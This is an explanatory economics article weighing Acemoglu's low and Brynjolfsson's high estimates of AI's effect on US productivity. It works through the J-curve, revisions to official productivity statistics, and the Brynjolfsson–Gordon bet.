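Brynjolfsson has also used Hulten's theorem. In *Machines of mind*, a Brookings Institution essay, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) supposed that generative AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive over a decade or two. If cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy, total output would rise by 18 percent. They meant this as an illustration, and the forecast they called reasonable was Goldman Sachs's, that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent.

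Brynjolfsson and his coauthors give an example in which AI raises productivity 27 times as much as Acemoglu estimates, yet they assume almost the same improvement per worker, 30 percent compared with his 27 percent. Most of the difference comes from the share of the economy affected, which is 60 percent in their example and 4.6 percent in his estimate. The rest arises because Acemoglu applies the improvement only to labor's share of costs.

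Baily and his coauthors thought a second effect would ultimately matter more. Cognitive workers also do research and put new ideas into practice, so making them more productive could speed up growth itself. If productivity was growing by 2 percent a year and the workers behind that growth became 20 percent more productive, productivity growth would rise to 2.4 percent. After ten years the economy would be about 4 percent larger than it would otherwise have been (the essay says 5), and the gap would keep compounding. In a more ambitious example, they combined the 18 percent gain with an extra percentage point of growth every year. Output nearly doubled in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third without AI. They assumed the extra point rather than deriving it from evidence about research.

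Acemoglu's formula cannot capture this effect because it weights each task by its present share of the economy, and a product that does not yet exist has a share of zero. In Brynjolfsson's story about Daedalus, the formula would include the savings on tunics and clay pots but leave out modern medicine. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* similarly objects that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, even though that effect could be the most important.

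Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate, which they say may make it too low. But they point out that ideas alone are not enough, because even if AI can suggest millions of new materials, scientists still have to test them in laboratories.

Acemoglu accepts that a breakthrough would change his forecast. In an early 2025 interview with Partridge, in *No need to run from the robots*, he said critics would have to find a much bigger cost saving, explain why AI would affect more than 5 percent of work, or show that it would do something revolutionary, such as curing all cancer. He also writes in his paper that AI may create new tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. These tasks could add to GDP while making people worse off.

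### Why gains may arrive late

Brynjolfsson also argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and AI become much more useful after companies have retrained their workers and redesigned their operations. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modeled what happens when official statistics mostly overlook that effort.

Suppose the staff of an insurance office work 100,000 hours a year and produce $5 million of output. In the first year of the office's AI project, they spend a tenth of their time reorganizing how they handle claims. In the second year they handle claims full time again, and the new system makes them 15 percent more productive than before the project.

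| Year | Hours on claims | Hours reorganizing | Recorded output | Recorded output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100,000 | 0 | $5.00 million | $50.00 |
| First | 90,000 | 10,000 | $4.50 million | $45.00 |
| Second | 100,000 | 0 | $5.75 million | $57.50 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 28 percent, but the office did not become less productive in the first year. Its staff used 10,000 hours to build a better way of working, which is an intangible asset. If that asset is worth the $500,000 of output they gave up, total output stayed at $5 million.

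In the second year, recorded productivity is too high instead of too low. Output is $750,000 higher than at the start, but some of that is a return on the asset. If the asset costs $100,000 a year in wear and in the money tied up in it, the true productivity gain is $650,000, or 13 percent rather than 15. On a graph, recorded productivity dips below the true level and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. In a whole economy, recorded growth is too low while companies are rapidly increasing this kind of investment, and too high when they slow down but still benefit from what they built.

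Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible assets linked to computer hardware and software would make American TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official level at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, they put the difference at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. These figures imply that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described the effects of AI itself at the time as small but growing.

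An error of 0.3 points is too small to explain why the computer boom faded. In a conversation with Krugman, *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025), Brynjolfsson said that labor productivity growth reached about 3 percent a year in the 1990s but has been around 1.4 percent since about 2005. He now thinks that mismeasurement may not be the main explanation and puts more weight on how long companies take to reorganize. When factory owners adopted electricity, they at first just replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. Large gains came 30 or 40 years later, when managers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of materials.

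The J-curve can't be used to predict how large the eventual gain will be. If the insurance office's new system had failed, its first year would have looked the same. The model gives a reason not to dismiss AI after a disappointing year or two, but a forecast of a boom needs other evidence.

Acemoglu also expects companies to adapt slowly. In the July 2026 essay that Huxiu translated, he recalls that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers gained little from it over the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor market targeting and compatibility problems. He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely in the next ten years.

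Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu agree that reorganization takes time but disagree about how long. Baily and his coauthors argued that generative AI could spread faster than electricity because companies can install it as software and workers can use it in plain language. Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years, so a large gain that arrived in the 2040s would not contradict it.

### Would large gains need artificial general intelligence?

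Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that for very large gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason across as wide a range of problems as a person can. He argued that current models fail at too many parts of real work, such as judging the mood of a room or connecting facts from different fields. He had told Partridge that if AGI arrived within two or three years, his figures would be "massive underestimates", but he did not expect it for at least five to ten years.

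Acemoglu's formula gives this view some support. If AI eliminated all labor costs in the exposed tasks, the simple version of the formula would give a productivity gain of 19.9 percent × 53.5 percent, or 10.6 percent over ten years. That is about one percentage point a year, still less than Brynjolfsson's doubling of productivity growth would require. A larger gain would require AI that affected many more tasks, much greater demand for the work that became cheaper, or the new goods and research that the formula leaves out.

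However, tools that do the same office tasks more cheaply and reliably, in more companies, would be enough to produce gains several times larger than Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, even without AGI. AGI might not settle the disagreement either. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

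### Is the low estimate a forecast for AI as now directed?

Acemoglu told Partridge that his estimate assumed AI would keep developing as it had over the previous two years. In his July 2026 essay, he warned that the industry was close to squandering AI's great potential by making it imitate people. He can therefore forecast a small gain from AI on its present course and still believe that a different kind of AI would achieve much more.

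Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent already includes a good deal of augmentation in Brynjolfsson's sense, not just so-so automation. The 27 percent saving came from a writing tool and a call-centre assistant, both of which helped people do their existing work. The 20 percent of tasks counted as exposed includes those in which AI would assist workers as well as those in which it would replace them. A further shift by companies towards augmentation would raise the estimate only by reaching more tasks or saving more on each.

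The larger gain would have to come from what Acemoglu calls new tasks. He told Lichtenberg that AI would make the most difference by letting workers do things they could not do before. Brynjolfsson similarly hopes for gains from new goods and reorganized companies. But Acemoglu has not estimated how much redirected AI would add, and he can't do so with his formula, because new tasks start with no share of GDP. He therefore has less quantitative support for his claim that better-directed AI would bring large gains than for his forecast that AI on its present course will bring small ones.

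## Has AI raised US productivity so far?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its 1.4 percent average over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson thought the economy was moving from the investment phase of his J-curve to a "harvest phase".

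He based this partly on a revision to the job figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first reported that employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, but in February it cut that to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. GDP appeared to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. That much growth with so few new workers implied a jump in productivity.

The revision explains only a small part of the 2.7 percent. It removed 403,000 jobs from a total of roughly 160 million, or about 0.25 percent. If hours fell in proportion, that added about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Most of the estimate came from strong output in a year when employers were barely hiring.

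Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, and that geopolitical or monetary trouble could offset the gains. He also said that many businesses still made minimal use of AI, though he had found a small group of "power users" who automated whole sequences of work and finished in hours what used to take weeks. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* pointed out that he has a commercial interest in the subject, since he co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI.

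### Does the 2.7 percent still stand?

The first official revision after the article supported his case. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left its output estimates unchanged, which raised its estimates of productivity. Later that month it lowered its estimate of productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. Figures from the data company Haver Analytics imply a reduction of about a percentage point in the annualized rate.

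By August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1 percent, based on the annual averages for 2024 and 2025. From the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, productivity grew by 2.5 percent. Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent is too high by either measure. One reason is that output in the nonfarm business sector grew more slowly in the fourth quarter than he expected, at an annual rate of only 1.3 percent.

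| Period | Growth in nonfarm business output per hour |
|---|---|
| Late 2007 to late 2019, yearly average | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026, yearly average | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the most recent quarter with figures, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, because the annualized rates within 2025 ranged from a fall of 0.9 percent to a rise of 5.2 percent. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity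 up 2.1 percent* (2026).

Brynjolfsson is right that productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. But it grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, which weakens the claim that it took off in 2025, and the 2.1 percent rate matches the average since 1947. Productivity grew faster in earlier technological booms. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity* puts growth at nearly 3.0 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and above 2.5 percent for a decade or longer in other booms linked to general-purpose technologies.

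Hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about half as much as productivity. Labor's share of output in the sector was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu both warn that automation could leave workers with less than a proportionate share of productivity gains, but these figures don't show whether AI is the cause.

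### Other reasons output per hour can rise

Carollo and colleagues, staff economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI appears to have had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect the technology to have large and lasting effects eventually.

The timing supports them. In official data since the start of 2024, four-quarter productivity growth was fastest in the year to the first quarter of 2024, at 3.3 percent, when businesses had had little time to put generative AI to work. Since the start of 2025 the rate has stayed between 2.0 and 2.9 percent, even though many more people now use AI and the systems are far more capable. AI may still have contributed, because growth might have slowed further without it as earlier boosts faded.

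The pandemic may have boosted productivity by pushing companies to digitize and reorganize their work. Even Robert Gordon, an economist known for his skepticism about new technology, expected the pandemic to help productivity a little (irvingwb, 2021, *The coming productivity growth*).

Spending on AI can also raise GDP before anyone benefits from using it. A new data center counts as investment, so building and equipping it adds to GDP even if its computers never make an office worker faster. Imported chips add much less, because GDP counts only domestic production. The Decoder suggested that AI spending might account for much of the growth Brynjolfsson cited.

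The spending raises productivity as well as GDP only if it raises output by a larger percentage than it raises hours worked. Suppose an economy works 1,000 hours and produces $80 of output per hour. Ten of those hours then move to designing and equipping data centers, work that produces $200 an hour. Total output rises from $80,000 to $81,200, so output per hour rises by 1.5 percent, although nobody has become better at their job or used AI. If the building boom ended and people returned to their old work, the gain would disappear.

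Once a data center is running, it can also raise labor productivity as extra capital, like the bakery's second oven. In a July note on how to monitor AI's effects, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore distinguished investment-led growth from a broader transformation of work. They saw limited signs of such a transformation in output and employment data.

Productivity also rises when companies work their existing people and machines harder. Suppose the bakery has a busy week, and the same bakers bake 10 percent more bread by working faster and keeping the ovens in constant use. Recorded hours and equipment are unchanged, so labor productivity and TFP both rise by 10 percent, even though the bakery has not found a better way to make bread.

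The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that tries to remove this effect. Since nobody can observe effort directly across the economy, the method estimates it mainly from changes in hours per worker, on the reasoning that companies short of staff tend both to lengthen the working week and to demand more in each hour. The calculation then subtracts the estimated change in utilization, meaning how intensively companies use their workers and equipment:

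Adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

Suppose labor productivity grows by 2.5 percent. If additional equipment and better-trained workers account for 1.0 point, TFP growth is 1.5 percent. If more intensive use of workers and machines accounts for another 0.8 points, adjusted TFP growth is 0.7 percent. AI could have contributed to that remainder, but so could better management or any other improvement.

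This adjustment matters for 2025, when output grew by 2.5 percent and hours by only 0.4 percent. Companies could have achieved that through better technology or by getting more effort from existing staff. But a low adjusted figure would not refute Brynjolfsson, because the adjustment does not add back the unrecorded investment in reorganization that his J-curve describes. In *The AI Moment?*, San Francisco Fed president Daly (2026) said in February that AI's effect on productivity growth remained uncertain.

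### How widely companies use AI

Acemoglu reads the evidence in 2026 as showing little wide adoption of AI beyond coding. If he is right, AI could be making programmers much more productive while raising productivity across the whole economy only slightly.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American companies and found that AI adoption was already widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains, especially in finance and high-skill services, so the benefits reach beyond software. But measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. The benefits seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs, which is closer to what Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu want from AI than to the automation they fear.

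The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) likewise described adoption as limited but rising, especially in the technology sector. Outside that sector, it found early signs of benefit among the few large companies furthest ahead with AI.

Other economists side with Brynjolfsson. Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains researchers found in individual workplaces were not yet showing up in national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026 after the large upward revision to productivity, which he took as a sign of gains from AI. But that revision came from the lower count of hours, and companies could have needed less labor for reasons other than AI.

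Ma reported that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research company, had found that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Brown accepted that earlier job cuts reflected overhiring during the pandemic, but argued that the cuts had continued even as the industry boomed. He concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth.

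Technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI, so gains should appear there first. But they also sell much of the equipment and computing that the AI boom requires, so their output could rise because customers are buying more AI, because their own staff are using it, or both. Similar gains in an industry that uses AI heavily but does not sell it, such as insurance, would be more persuasive evidence that using AI raises productivity.

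National statistics are also too coarse for a direct test of Acemoglu's forecast, which comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year. The Bureau revised productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 alone by 0.7 points at an annual rate, ten times as much. Average productivity growth has risen by 0.7 points since 2019, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. Acemoglu's estimate would be about right if AI were responsible for a tenth of that increase and far too low if it were responsible for all of it, but the national figures would be the same in both cases.

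### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson has a public bet on productivity with Gordon, who argues that the slow growth of recent decades may last. Brynjolfsson predicted that productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They staked $400, but Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

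He is well ahead. Growth of 1.8 percent a year for ten years would raise productivity by 19.5 percent. According to the Bureau, productivity grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, a period of 6.75 years. That makes a total increase of about 15.8 percent:

1.022^6.75 ≈ 1.158

To reach 19.5 percent, productivity has to rise by another 3.2 percent in the remaining 3.25 years:

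(1.195 ÷ 1.158)^(1 ÷ 3.25) − 1 ≈ 1.0 percent a year

Because the Bureau rounds its average, the growth Brynjolfsson still needs could be between about 0.9 and 1.1 percent a year. This calculation counts growth during the first quarter of 2020, and the result would change slightly if the bet instead starts from that quarter's level. Either way, Gordon can now win only if productivity grows considerably more slowly than it did between 2007 and 2019, or if the Bureau revises its past figures down.

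Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory in February 2026, according to a geekway newsletter by one of his friends and co-founders. The newsletter, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, was less cautious, though its author admitted that the title should have said "probably here".

Winning the bet would show that Brynjolfsson was right to expect faster growth, but not that AI caused it. The terms count productivity gains from any source, including pandemic reorganization and data center construction, and the period began almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. If productivity growth fell back to its pre-pandemic rate of 1.5 percent a year for the rest of the decade, the ten-year average would still be about 2.0 percent and Brynjolfsson would win.
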